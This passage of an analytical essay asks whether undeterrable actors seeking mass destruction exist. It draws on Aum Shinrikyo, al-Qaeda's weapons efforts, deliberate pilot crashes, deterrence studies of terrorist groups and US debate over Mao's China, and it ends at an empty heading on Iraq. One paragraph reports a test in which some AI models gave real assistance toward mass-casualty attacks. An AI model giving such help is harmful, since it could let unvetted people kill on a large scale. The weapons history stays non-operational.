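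Even a perfect count would go out of date. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list, since people's experiences can change whether they belong to it. He proposes that totalitarianism produces a significant fraction of its members, but this remains a conjecture, because his main illustration is a character in a novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The history of Aum Shinrikyo is much better evidence for his general point that membership changes with experience.

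### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo has come closer to mass destruction than any other apocalyptic group, and has left more evidence of how it tried. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, summarises what they learned in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a half-blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He renamed himself Shoko Asahara and by 1985 was predicting an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. He later taught that the apocalypse was inevitable and that only members would survive it, and finally that the cult should bring it about. The cult had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

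The violence also grew in steps. When a follower drowned by accident during a ritual in late 1988, Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention from the authorities. A few months later the cult killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. Then it killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won very few votes. Bleek thinks this defeat changed the cult's aim from surviving the apocalypse to starting it.

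Aum had money and educated recruits. Followers gave it hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the journalist Peter Bergen in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). It spent some of the money on far-fetched projects, sending members to Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to look for an earthquake machine and buying land in Australia to prospect for uranium. Its biological and chemical programmes were more serious. Between 1990 and 1993 it repeatedly released what it believed were biological weapons, in Tokyo and near two American naval bases, but as far as investigators can tell it killed no one. Members who accidentally exposed themselves were also unharmed. Its attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin, on 20 March 1995, killed 13 people and injured thousands.

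Bleek attributes Aum's failures as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the task. The cult had a short attention span, and the head of its biological programme had relevant degrees but little of the practical skill the work needed. After police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, the cult feared a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which set it back by more than a year. Asahara himself concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

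A single case cannot show that people who want an apocalypse will always be too incompetent to cause one, and Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept. Terrorists are not generally uneducated either. Bergen and a colleague looked at 79 jihadists behind five major attacks and found that all the masterminds had university degrees and more than half of the attackers had attended university. According to CNAS (2011), the think tank that published the interviews with Aum's leaders, the Aum study likens dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, since many turn out to be harmless and a few do not, though nobody knows what share of them is dangerous.

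Aum also weakens the argument that a group needs many members who share the motive. Roughly a dozen members of the inner circle, about one member in 800, carried out the attacks. Others staffed the weapons facilities, and many of them probably did not know what they were making. One man's belief, a dozen accomplices and thousands of donors were enough to produce a nerve agent. The dozen had not joined to kill. Each crime made the next easier and made leaving more dangerous, so people who would have been harmless in 1985 were spreading poison ten years later. This fits the view that anyone may become undeterrable better than the view that a fixed share of people always are.

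### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda did not share Aum's beliefs about the end of the world, but it pursued mass-casualty weapons for longer. Osama bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's investigation of these efforts after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reports in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that nuclear and large-scale biological weapons were the group's top priority. Senior leaders ran both programmes in strict secrecy, and bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, personally supervised the work on anthrax.

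Analysts disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, that it recruited trained scientists in Afghanistan, and that only the American invasion stopped its anthrax work. Harmouch suggests that without the invasion and Pakistan's help, the group might have obtained a working nuclear device. Bergen is more sceptical. Bin Laden told a sympathetic Pakistani nuclear scientist that he had fissile material, but Bergen thinks this was almost certainly false and that the group had probably bought radioactive waste. The scientist gave him a sketch of a bomb, but the group was still very far from having one. Islamic State taxed a population larger than New York City's at its height, but it never got beyond crude chemical weapons.

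In June 2003 the American government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with weapons of mass destruction within two years. No such attack came. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that senior public figures and political scientists also wrongly predicted a mass-casualty event within five or ten years. Harmouch credits intelligence agencies with preventing attacks, and quotes a former acting director of the CIA who agrees. The former director had obvious reasons to think so, and Harmouch heads a security consultancy, but Mowatt-Larssen also considers disruption a likely explanation. He suggests, too, that al-Qaeda's leaders may have been unwilling to settle for anything smaller than another 11 September, citing Zawahiri's decision to cancel a planned gas attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". His other suggestion is that much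 of their talk may have been sabre-rattling. Stenersen's *Al-Qaeda's Quest for Non-Conventional Weapons, 1996-2006* (2007) adds that the group's loose network hindered innovation.

These explanations have very different implications for how common the motive is. If the police and the CIA stopped al-Qaeda, it was a group that would have killed on a huge scale if it could. The case is little evidence of who would do so if al-Qaeda's leaders were bluffing. Pure bluff is hard to reconcile with the planning of the anthrax project, which was hidden from al-Qaeda's own followers, because a bluffer would have no need to do that.

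But al-Qaeda wanted these weapons for political ends. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a purported insider's manuscript, according to which the group's leaders first saw them as a way to deter the United States. Saif al-Adel, now its de facto leader, made a similar case in a 2023 book. Mowatt-Larssen interprets the programme as preparation for attack, and al-Qaeda may have had both purposes. Either way, it wanted a world left to rule. Al-Qaeda is therefore evidence that some organisations would kill tens of thousands of people, but poor evidence that any would destroy civilization. Whether retaliation could have deterred it is a separate question.

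### A measured rate: airline pilots

Aum and al-Qaeda both wanted to cause more destruction than they could. To learn what people do when they have the means, we can look at airline pilots. They are a large group, and a pilot at the controls can kill everyone on board within minutes, with little preparation. The threat of punishment can't deter a pilot who intends to die.

A few airline pilots have deliberately crashed planes with passengers aboard. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, locked his captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A Mozambican captain had killed 33 people in the same way in 2013, and Moroccan investigators blamed a captain for a crash that killed 44 in 1994. Investigators disagree about whether a SilkAir crash in 1997 and an EgyptAir crash in 1999 were deliberate. The Malaysia Airlines flight that vanished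 in 2014 and a China Eastern flight that crashed in 2022 are also suspected cases. That makes three to seven cases in the thirty years from 1994 to 2023, depending on how many of the doubtful ones we count.

Airlines flew roughly 800 million flights in those years, so there was one such crash for every 115 to 270 million flights. If the world had roughly 200,000 airline pilots on average, they worked about six million pilot-years. The rate per pilot was then between one in two million and slightly over one in a million per year. At that rate, between one pilot in 50,000 and one in 21,000 would cause such a crash over a forty-year career. With so few cases, chance alone could put the observed rate far from the true one. If only three crashes were deliberate, the true rate could be nearly five times lower or three times higher.

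This is close to the one in a million that Sotos assumed for destroying civilization, but the agreement is a coincidence. Lubitz wanted to die and was willing to kill 149 other people, but nothing suggests that he wanted to kill as many as he could. None of the seven planes came down in a city, although a pilot who wanted the most deaths could have aimed for one. A pilot can also act on a mood that lasts an hour, whereas a person making a weapon has to keep wanting mass death for months or years. These differences suggest that the rate for mass destruction is lower, perhaps much lower. If one in a thousand of these pilots would also have released a doomsday pathogen, and Sotos's 180,000 scientists were like them, the median lifespan of civilization would be about 3,900 years instead of 3.8. The one in a thousand is invented, and we can't estimate the real fraction from the crashes.

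Airlines also select their pilots, and doctors examine them regularly. People without such checks may be more dangerous, so their rate may be higher. The pilot cases still show that screening and training do not reduce the fraction of undeterrable people to zero, at least for killings of a hundred or so.

### What can we learn from attacks that never happened?

Nobody has started an engineered pandemic to destroy civilization, and no terrorist has exploded a nuclear bomb. Whether this is reassuring depends on how many people could have done so. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n.

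The rule follows from the survival formula, (1 − p)^n, which here gives the chance that n people with the means all hold back. We find the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, because a clean record would be surprising at any higher value. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

If 100 people have had the means to cause mass destruction and none has used them, the chance that any one person with the means would use them could still be as high as 3 per cent. At 3 per cent, the chance that at least one of the next 100 people would do so is 95 per cent, so doubling the number of capable people could make an attack almost certain. The record does not show that an attack is likely, since the chance per person could just as well be zero. To establish that fewer than one person in a million would attack,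 we would need to have seen three million people with the means hold back.

The nine nuclear-armed states have had the bomb for about 500 years combined, and none has used it in war since Nagasaki. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk of such use at 0.6 per cent a year per state, or about 5 per cent a year for all nine. Eighty years without nuclear use in war therefore do not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

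The rule gives no limit for terrorist groups. As far as anyone knows, none has ever had a nuclear bomb or a pathogen that could kill millions, so n is zero. The absence of such attacks is good evidence that the weapons are hard to get, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how many groups would use them. Aum's history is more informative about motive than the histories of all the groups that never tried to get such weapons, because Aum spent years and a lot of money trying.

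The sample of pilots is too small to settle much. Investigators have attributed three crashes to a pilot without much dispute, and none of them hit a city. Three cases are too few for the approximation, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 63 per cent on the share of such pilots who would aim for a city. Counting all seven crashes lowers the limit to 35 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the people who get the means in future will resemble those who have had them so far. These have mostly been heads of government, military officers and scientists in state laboratories, all chosen by some institution. AI may give the means to others. Bergen cites a test in which Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation, asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third of the models gave "real assistance"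 towards a mass-casualty attack. It is uncertain whether that help would be enough for a novice. If it were, people whom no institution had vetted could cause mass destruction, and the restraint of presidents and generals would be a poor guide to how they would behave.

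## Were terrorists undeterrable?

Al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 convinced the American government that it faced an enemy no threat could deter. In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy* (2002), President George W. Bush said that the promise of massive retaliation "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend". He also argued for a version of the Growth premise, saying that the attacks had cost a few hundred thousand dollars, less than a single tank, and that small groups could gain the power to strike great nations as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons spread. He concluded that the United States had to be ready to strike first.

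His administration made the claim official that September in its National Security Strategy. The chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, gave three reasons why traditional deterrence would not work on terrorists: they wanted wanton destruction, they sought martyrdom, and they had no state to retaliate against. It was more cautious about hostile governments, saying only that retaliatory threats were "less likely to work" against them. It also recommended preparing to limit the damage from such weapons, because enemies might give up on them if using them would not achieve their aims. That is deterrence by denial, so the administration had ruled out only deterrence by punishment. It did not always keep to this distinction. In May 2003 an official speaking for the White House (2003) rejected any policy of containment or deterrence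 and called for destroying the enemy "completely and utterly".

Schelling thought a threat needed to come with a promise that the enemy would be safe if he complied. A policy of destroying the enemy whatever he does makes no such promise. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, lists this among the obstacles to deterring al-Qaeda, which knew that the United States wanted to eradicate it rather than coexist with it. The policy cannot explain al-Qaeda's hostility, which predated it, but it could still have affected groups that had not yet decided whether to help al-Qaeda.

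Critics of deterrence often cite *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency, because it calls the concept "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. But Davis and Jenkins wanted to broaden deterrence rather than abandon it. They described al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, recruiters, foot soldiers, preachers and sympathisers, some of whom had a great deal to lose. A rich man who secretly funds terrorism and enjoys his comforts is easier to deter than bin Laden. They found that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, and that dying in a failed mission appeals to them less than dying in a spectacular one. They therefore proposed measures ranging from winning people over, through threats and better defences, to crushing one group to deter the next.

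### Irrational, fanatical and hard to find

*Deterring Terrorism*, by the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), was the fullest reply to the Bush administration. They identified three arguments against deterrence: that terrorists are irrational, that they value their aims above anything a state could threaten, and that nobody can find them to punish them.

Trager and Zagorcheva had the least trouble answering the objection that terrorists are irrational. Research on terrorist groups shows that most rank their goals, choose tactics to suit them, and set doctrine aside when that serves their interests. Al-Qaeda, for example, agreed to cooperate with Iraq's secular Baathists against the United States. But they make this claim about groups, and expressly not about every individual terrorist. It therefore offers little reassurance about Bostrom's easy-bomb world, where a deluded man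 could act without anyone's approval.

They regard fanatical motivation as the most serious difficulty. One of their answers is that an attack takes a long time and involves many people, and that a much weaker threat can work if it applies early. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a recruit. On the eve of an attack with an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected punishment would have to exceed 80 to stop him. Two years earlier, when the plan has perhaps a 5 per cent chance of success, an expected punishment of just over 5 is enough, such as a one-in-ten risk of losing something worth 60. Someone willing to die in an attack that is certain to succeed may also be unwilling to spend years on a plan that will probably fail. But the early stages are the hardest for the police to detect.

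Their other answer is to threaten the cause itself. If terrorists are fighting for a homeland, for example, a state that can make that homeland harder to win has leverage over them, even if they do not fear death or prison.

Deterrence may still work when terrorists are hard to find. A state can damage a group's cause without locating any of its members, by arming the government the group is fighting, aiding the group's rivals, or stopping it from raising money abroad. Less committed people, like ordinary criminals, fear punishment even if the police catch only some of them. The most committed care so much about their cause that even a moderate risk to it may restrain them.

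But some terrorists want retaliation, because a brutal response brings them recruits. L is then negative, and a bigger threat makes the attack more attractive. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend narrowly aimed reprisals that spare bystanders. That reduces the problem, but it depends on the victims staying calm after a massacre, and the attackers may reasonably doubt that they will.

### Which groups could a state deter?

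Trager and Zagorcheva classify groups by how much the members value their political goals compared with life, liberty and property, and by whether the threatened state could tolerate any of those goals.

| Commitment to the cause | State could accept some of the group's aims | Aims precisely opposed to the state's |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Threaten life, liberty or property, preferably early | Threaten life, liberty or property, preferably early |
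| Extreme | Threaten the cause, and offer to leave it alone | No threat works for long |

They think denial can help against all of them. They argue that, from the American point of view, the great majority of the 42 foreign organisations on the State Department's terrorist list were mainly concerned with local conflicts, and only parts of al-Qaeda belonged among the extreme and wholly opposed. Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s would surely have belonged there too. The classification therefore supports the premise that some groups are undeterrable, but suggests that they are rare.

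Evidence from courts and police supports their claim about less committed people. Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues (2023) compared arrests, charges, convictions and sentences for terrorism in 28 European Union countries between 2006 and 2021. Terrorism fell where arrests and convictions became more likely, but longer sentences had no clear deterrent effect and showed signs of backfiring. Criminologists find much the same for ordinary crime, where the chance of getting caught matters more than the severity of the penalty. In the inequality, raising r worked better than raising L. However, the data describe the average offender and provide little evidence about the most determined.

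Deterring committed groups takes an offer as well as a threat. Trager and Zagorcheva's example is Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, which drove about 400,000 people from their homes but did not stop Hezbollah's rockets. The two sides then reached an agreement. Hezbollah undertook not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel not to attack Lebanese civilians, though they went on fighting each other in southern Lebanon. When Trager and Zagorcheva wrote, this bargain had broadly held for nine years. In July 2006 Hezbollah raided across the border and captured two Israeli soldiers, setting off a 34-day war. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. This suggests that he had been reckless but could be deterred by a threat he believed. The border then stayed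 mostly quiet until October 2023.

Trager and Zagorcheva warn that an extreme group facing effective retaliation may stay quiet while it builds up for a bigger strike and its enemy grows complacent. They call this temporary deterrence, and Hamas later provided an example. On 7 October 2023 its fighters and their allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The Israeli army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that its intelligence officers had wrongly believed for years that Hamas did not want a large war. Israel had fought Hamas repeatedly in Gaza, and many Israeli strategists believed that each round taught Hamas to expect defeat. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, calls this model cumulative deterrence. The attack is strong evidence against relying on it, though other lessons are possible. Hamas's leaders may have accepted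 ruin, or they may have overestimated their allies, since they had tried to persuade Iran and Hezbollah to join in.

A state has only so many spies, soldiers and diplomats, so a threat that would deter one group may not be credible against ten. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N leaves this out because it holds p constant as N grows. If each group becomes less likely to be punished as capable actors multiply, p rises with N and the danger grows faster than the formula predicts. Trager and Zagorcheva propose threatening to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, so that each tries to be a little less violent than the others. This might restrain groups that want to survive and keep fighting, but not one that is content to be the most dangerous.

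### A test in the southern Philippines

Testing deterrence is hard because a group that does nothing may never have wanted to act. Bowen notes in *Deterring Mass-Casualty Terrorism* (2002) that a failure is obvious, but nobody can prove that a threat caused a success. Trager and Zagorcheva looked for a group that had already committed the act to be deterred and then faced a sudden increase in threats. They chose the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which had fought the Philippine government for Muslim self-rule for decades.

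Western and Asian intelligence sources reported that the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) had opened its main camp to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request. In 2000 the Philippine army overran that camp, but the group fought on, which suggests that force alone would not change its behaviour. After September 2001 the American and Philippine governments threatened to put the MILF on the American list of terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the region could lose $30 million in aid unless the MILF broke with Jemaah Islamiyah, the group behind the Bali bombing of 2002. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiyah. It later gave the army intelligence about a kidnapping gang that had broken away from it, and helped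 in operations against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller and more violent group nearby.

From January to July 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers used force against Abu Sayyaf, trying to neutralise it and free three hostages. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived. One hostage came out alive and two died. The group lost its stronghold on the island of Basilan, moved to the island of Jolo and continued its bombings. Trager and Zagorcheva conclude that threats combined with accommodation achieved more than force.

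The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The quoted warnings from the ambassador date from May and October 2003, after the MILF had made its promise, though the threat of listing was probably being discussed earlier. The October warning also implies that the ties still existed. Within a week of the September 11 attacks, the MILF had rejected a call for holy war against the United States from the Taliban, al-Qaeda's hosts in Afghanistan, so its interests may have diverged from al-Qaeda's without any threat. The MILF and Abu Sayyaf were also not comparable. The MILF had thousands of fighters and a demand that the government could partly meet, whereas Abu Sayyaf had a few hundred fighters and lived largely off ransoms.

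Later events support the offer more clearly than the threat. The MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014, and in 2019 its chairman became head of a new autonomous Muslim region. But its break with jihadists was incomplete. In January 2015 Philippine police killed a Jemaah Islamiyah bomb-maker in an area where the MILF and a splinter group both had fighters, and 44 police commandos died in the battle that followed. Abu Sayyaf at first became more dangerous, as Trager and Zagorcheva had feared. One of its leaders pledged loyalty to Islamic State and in 2017 helped seize the city of Marawi, where more than a thousand people died. In 2024 the Philippine military declared the group dismantled. Force had eventually worked, but it took two decades of fighting and left a city in ruins. A group with a nuclear bomb or a pathogen would have to be stopped much sooner.

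### Al-Qaeda's leaders

The political scientist Alex Wilner argues that the United States had hardly tried to deter al-Qaeda before 11 September, so the attacks were not a failure of deterrence. It had withdrawn from Lebanon after the 1983 bombings and from Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993, and it had not responded to the attack on the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. Bin Laden concluded that America was a paper tiger. After the 11 September attacks, Abu al-Walid al-Masri, a leading al-Qaeda thinker, denounced him as a "catastrophic leader" who had misjudged American power and lost the Taliban's emirate.

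On this account bin Laden was reckless, and a credible threat might have stopped him. But he went on planning attacks after the invasion of Afghanistan, when he could no longer doubt that the United States would retaliate. By then the invasion had taken away most of what a threat could have put at risk, so his later planning does not show whether a credible threat in 2000 would have worked. Masri's anger shows that some people near the top of al-Qaeda valued the emirate enough to regret losing it.

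In *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (2010), Wilner also studied whether killing commanders influences those who remain. He compared the Taliban's attacks shortly before and after the deaths of four commanders. The attacks became less professional and failed more often, which he interprets as partly a coercive effect. But he studied only four cases, and attacks in Afghanistan varied for other reasons, such as the season. The results also fit the simpler explanation that inexperienced successors did worse. Sin insists on distinguishing killings meant to reduce a group's abilities from those meant to change its decisions. A commander's death deters his replacement if it frightens him, but not if he is merely incompetent and as willing to attack as ever.

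Sin also credits Wilner with the idea of deterrence by delegitimization. Terrorists value popularity and religious approval, so they have something to lose when respected people condemn their methods. Bin Laden's deputy Zawahiri felt this pressure. In 2005 he warned the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, that filmed beheadings were costing the movement Muslim support. But Zarqawi went on killing civilians until his death in 2006. In 2007 Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, a founding ideologue of Egyptian jihadism, renounced its violence from prison, and Zawahiri answered him with a book defending it. Such pressure may restrain a movement that needs admirers, but an apocalyptic group that expects everyone else to perish has no reason to want their approval.

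### Making attacks look pointless

Deterrence by denial does not require finding something that terrorists fear to lose. In *How to Deter Terrorism* (2012), Matthew Kroenig and Barry Pavel, who had both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, divided denial into two kinds. Tactical denial persuades terrorists that an attack will fail, and strategic denial persuades them that even a successful attack will not get them what they want. The article is conceptual, with no statistical test, and claims only that deterrence can contribute to a strategy against terrorism.

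There are documented cases of tactical denial. In 2003 Iyman Faris, an Ohio lorry driver working for al-Qaeda, told his handlers that "the weather is too hot", meaning that the Brooklyn Bridge was too well built and guarded for him to cut its cables as planned. Nothing suggests that he had become more afraid of punishment.

Bowen thinks denial buys time at best. A group that cannot hit one target may look for another, possibly with unforeseen and worse methods, and he suggests 11 September may have been such a case. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier targets than better-guarded buildings in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva count this as a success for denial, since al-Qaeda would have done more damage if it could have hit its first choice. Both readings can be right, because diverting an attack from one embassy to another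 saves few lives, while diverting a group from a nuclear bomb to a lorry bomb prevents a catastrophe. The argument about undeterrable actors therefore depends on whether all the routes to mass death are hard, since a determined group will look for the easiest.

Strategic denial is useful against fewer attackers. Davis and Jenkins urged the United States to show that it would absorb any blow and recover, so that the idea of bringing it down would look ridiculous. This could discourage people who hope an attack will change American policy, but not those whose goal is the killing itself, because they succeed as soon as the weapon works.

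### Would a government give terrorists a bomb?

A terrorist group would find it far easier to get a nuclear weapon from a government than to make one. In his West Point speech, Bush warned that "unbalanced dictators" could secretly pass such weapons to terrorist allies, a fear that helped justify the invasion of Iraq. If a government could anonymously destroy an enemy's city through terrorists, r would be close to zero and deterrence between states would fail too.

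In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press tested the assumption of anonymity against a decade of terrorist incidents. Investigators identified the perpetrators of 97 per cent of attacks on the United States or a major ally that killed ten or more people. Lieber and Press argue that tracing a group to its sponsor would then be fairly easy, because few states sponsor terrorism and most sponsored groups have only one sponsor. By their count, only one such state, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A ruler who gave terrorists a bomb would therefore risk his regime with little chance of escaping blame.

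Their figures come from attacks with ordinary weapons, whose perpetrators often leave remains, accomplices or a claim of responsibility. A nuclear explosion would destroy some of this evidence, but it would also set off the largest investigation in history. The argument is persuasive about rulers who expect to survive if they keep their weapons, because giving one to terrorists would put their most valuable possession in the hands of people they cannot fully trust. It is weaker for rulers already facing overthrow.

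A threat against a government restrains its scientists and guards only as far as the government controls them. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Pakistan's government denied having authorised it. His case suggests that this control can be poor.

Those who want stronger threats face a trade-off. Davis and Jenkins recommend telling every state and organisation that it will face the "full wrath" of the United States if it even tolerates terrorists acquiring such weapons, and that Washington will lower its standards of evidence in assigning guilt. Lower standards make punishment more likely for guilty and innocent governments alike, and a government that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to refuse the terrorists. Fisher criticises the United States for being too vague. He wants it to promise to overthrow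 any regime that supplies such weapons, and to be more explicit that it could respond with nuclear weapons. President Jacques Chirac had made a similar threat in January 2006, when he said that France was prepared to use nuclear weapons against states that sponsored terrorism against it. But Fisher doubts that the Americans would carry out such threats, and he concludes that their scruples keep them from deterring the people behind terrorism.

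He goes too far in claiming that only such brutal policies would work. Financiers have money and a place in society to lose, so a government can threaten to freeze their bank accounts or put them on trial instead of bombing a city. His argument is stronger for the core members of a network, because the remaining targets are their families and holy places. Trager and Zagorcheva expect that threats against relatives would mostly win the terrorists new supporters.

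Davis and Jenkins also suggested a deterrent that doesn't depend on retaliation. If people in the Middle East understood that smallpox released in America would soon spread to their own countries and kill huge numbers of people, a group that claimed to fight for them might hesitate to release it. This kind of deterrence, called entanglement, has no effect on someone who wants everyone to die.

### Is it enough to deter part of a network?

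Deterring financiers, hosts and allies does not deter the leaders who want mass death. Trager and Zagorcheva accept this, and want the United States to deter the others so that it can concentrate its forces on al-Qaeda. The sceptics reply that deterring nine tenths of a network offers little reassurance if one attack is enough for a catastrophe.

How much it helps to deter supporters depends on what the remaining core needs from other people. Suppose the core needs a financier, a host country and a supplier of nuclear material, and has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each. Its chance of finding all three is 12.5 per cent. If threats cut each chance to 20 per cent, its chance of finding all three falls to 0.8 per cent, about a sixteenth of what it was. Threatening to punish people who can be deterred therefore also works as a form of denial against people who cannot, because it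 lowers their chance of success.

The result is much worse if any one of many helpers will do. Suppose the core needs one corrupt guard, and any of ten guards could supply the material. If each has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the core finds at least one with 89 per cent probability. Threats that cut each guard's chance to 5 per cent still leave the core with a 40 per cent chance. To get that below 10 per cent, the threats would have to cut each guard's chance to about 1 per cent.

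Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both depended on many kinds of helpers, so governments had many people they could threaten. Threatening helpers can achieve less when a weapon requires fewer of them. If one trained person could make a pathogen that killed millions, governments would have nobody else to deter.

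## Were "rogue regimes" undeterrable?

Governments should be easier to deter than terrorists because they have territory, an army and power to lose, and everyone knows where to find them. American officials and commentators have nevertheless described China in the 1960s, and later Iraq, Iran and North Korea, as beyond deterrence. These claims were often stronger than that of the 2002 National Security Strategy, which held only that threats were less likely to work on such governments. We can compare these predictions with what the governments did, but only China and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Iraq and Iran therefore show how leaders responded to threats, but not how they would have behaved with a bomb.

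### Mao's China

As China's nuclear programme advanced in the early 1960s, officials in Washington saw the country as extremist and irrational, and doubted that deterrence would work on it. Gady (2017) writes that Americans saw China as the nuclear "rogue state" of the decade. The columnist Stewart Alsop wrote about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and urged the government to bomb China's nuclear sites. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct what the government thought and planned. They quote a January 1961 estimate in which the CIA warned that more nuclear states would "increase the chances for irrational and desperate action". Bostrom raised the same worry nearly sixty years later, though the CIA applied it to states. According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event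 of the 1960s.

In November 1957, Mao Zedong told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of humanity, or even half (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, 1957). He said this would not be so bad, because imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within a century. His remarks gave reason to worry because, taken literally, they put him close to being an apocalyptic actor.

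But he was talking about a war that his enemies would start. In the same speech he called the prospect very scary, said that the communist countries should use all means to secure fifteen years of peace, and admitted that China had only grenades. A leader armed only with grenades has good reason to tell a nuclear power that its bombs do not frighten him. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev seems to have understood this. In July 1963 he told Kennedy's envoy that those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest, and that China would become more restrained once it had them.

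Kennedy was not convinced. He wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities, sounded out Moscow about joint action, and discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's leader. American planners thought China's government was too irrational to have nuclear weapons, and in December 1963, a few weeks after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed many sorties, which is probably why they also proposed looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

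Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued in an October 1963 study that China's leaders were cautious and would remain so because the United States could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that they would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. According to the National Security Archive, a major State Department study that month saw the bomb's military value to China as a deterrent against attack on its territory. In April 1964 Johnson added that a preventive strike would delay China's nuclear program by perhaps four or five years, might miss important sites, and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American bases. George Rathjens, an arms control official, objected that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. If he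 was right, China could deter the United States more easily than the United States could deter China.

In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to attack it without provocation. The title of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits Robert Johnson's work. Burr and Richelson are more careful about giving it the credit, since Moscow had refused to take part in an attack, and the president did not want war with China and was campaigning as the candidate of peace.

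A strike might also have hit the wrong place. American intelligence agencies believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but there was no such reactor. In August 1964 they estimated that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested one on 16 October, using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that Washington had thought unfinished. A raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant running.

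On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has never used them. It did take risks with conventional weapons. In March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about thirty men, although the Soviet Union had a vastly larger nuclear arsenal. In August Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear sites. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the threat was serious, but Beijing backed down within weeks and agreed to talk about the border.

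Burr and Richelson conclude that the officials who predicted Chinese caution were far more accurate than Kennedy, and that an attack would have done far more harm than good. The case is strong evidence against taking a leader's talk about mass death at face value, but weaker evidence that American threats restrained China. If Robert Johnson was right, China wanted the bomb for its own protection and had no plans to use it that needed deterring.

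It also does not show that Mao cared about Chinese lives. The famine he caused between 1959 and 1961 killed tens of millions of people, and he stayed in power. A threat to kill many Chinese people might therefore have meant less to him than a threat to his rule or to the weapons that protected it.

### Saddam Hussein's Iraq

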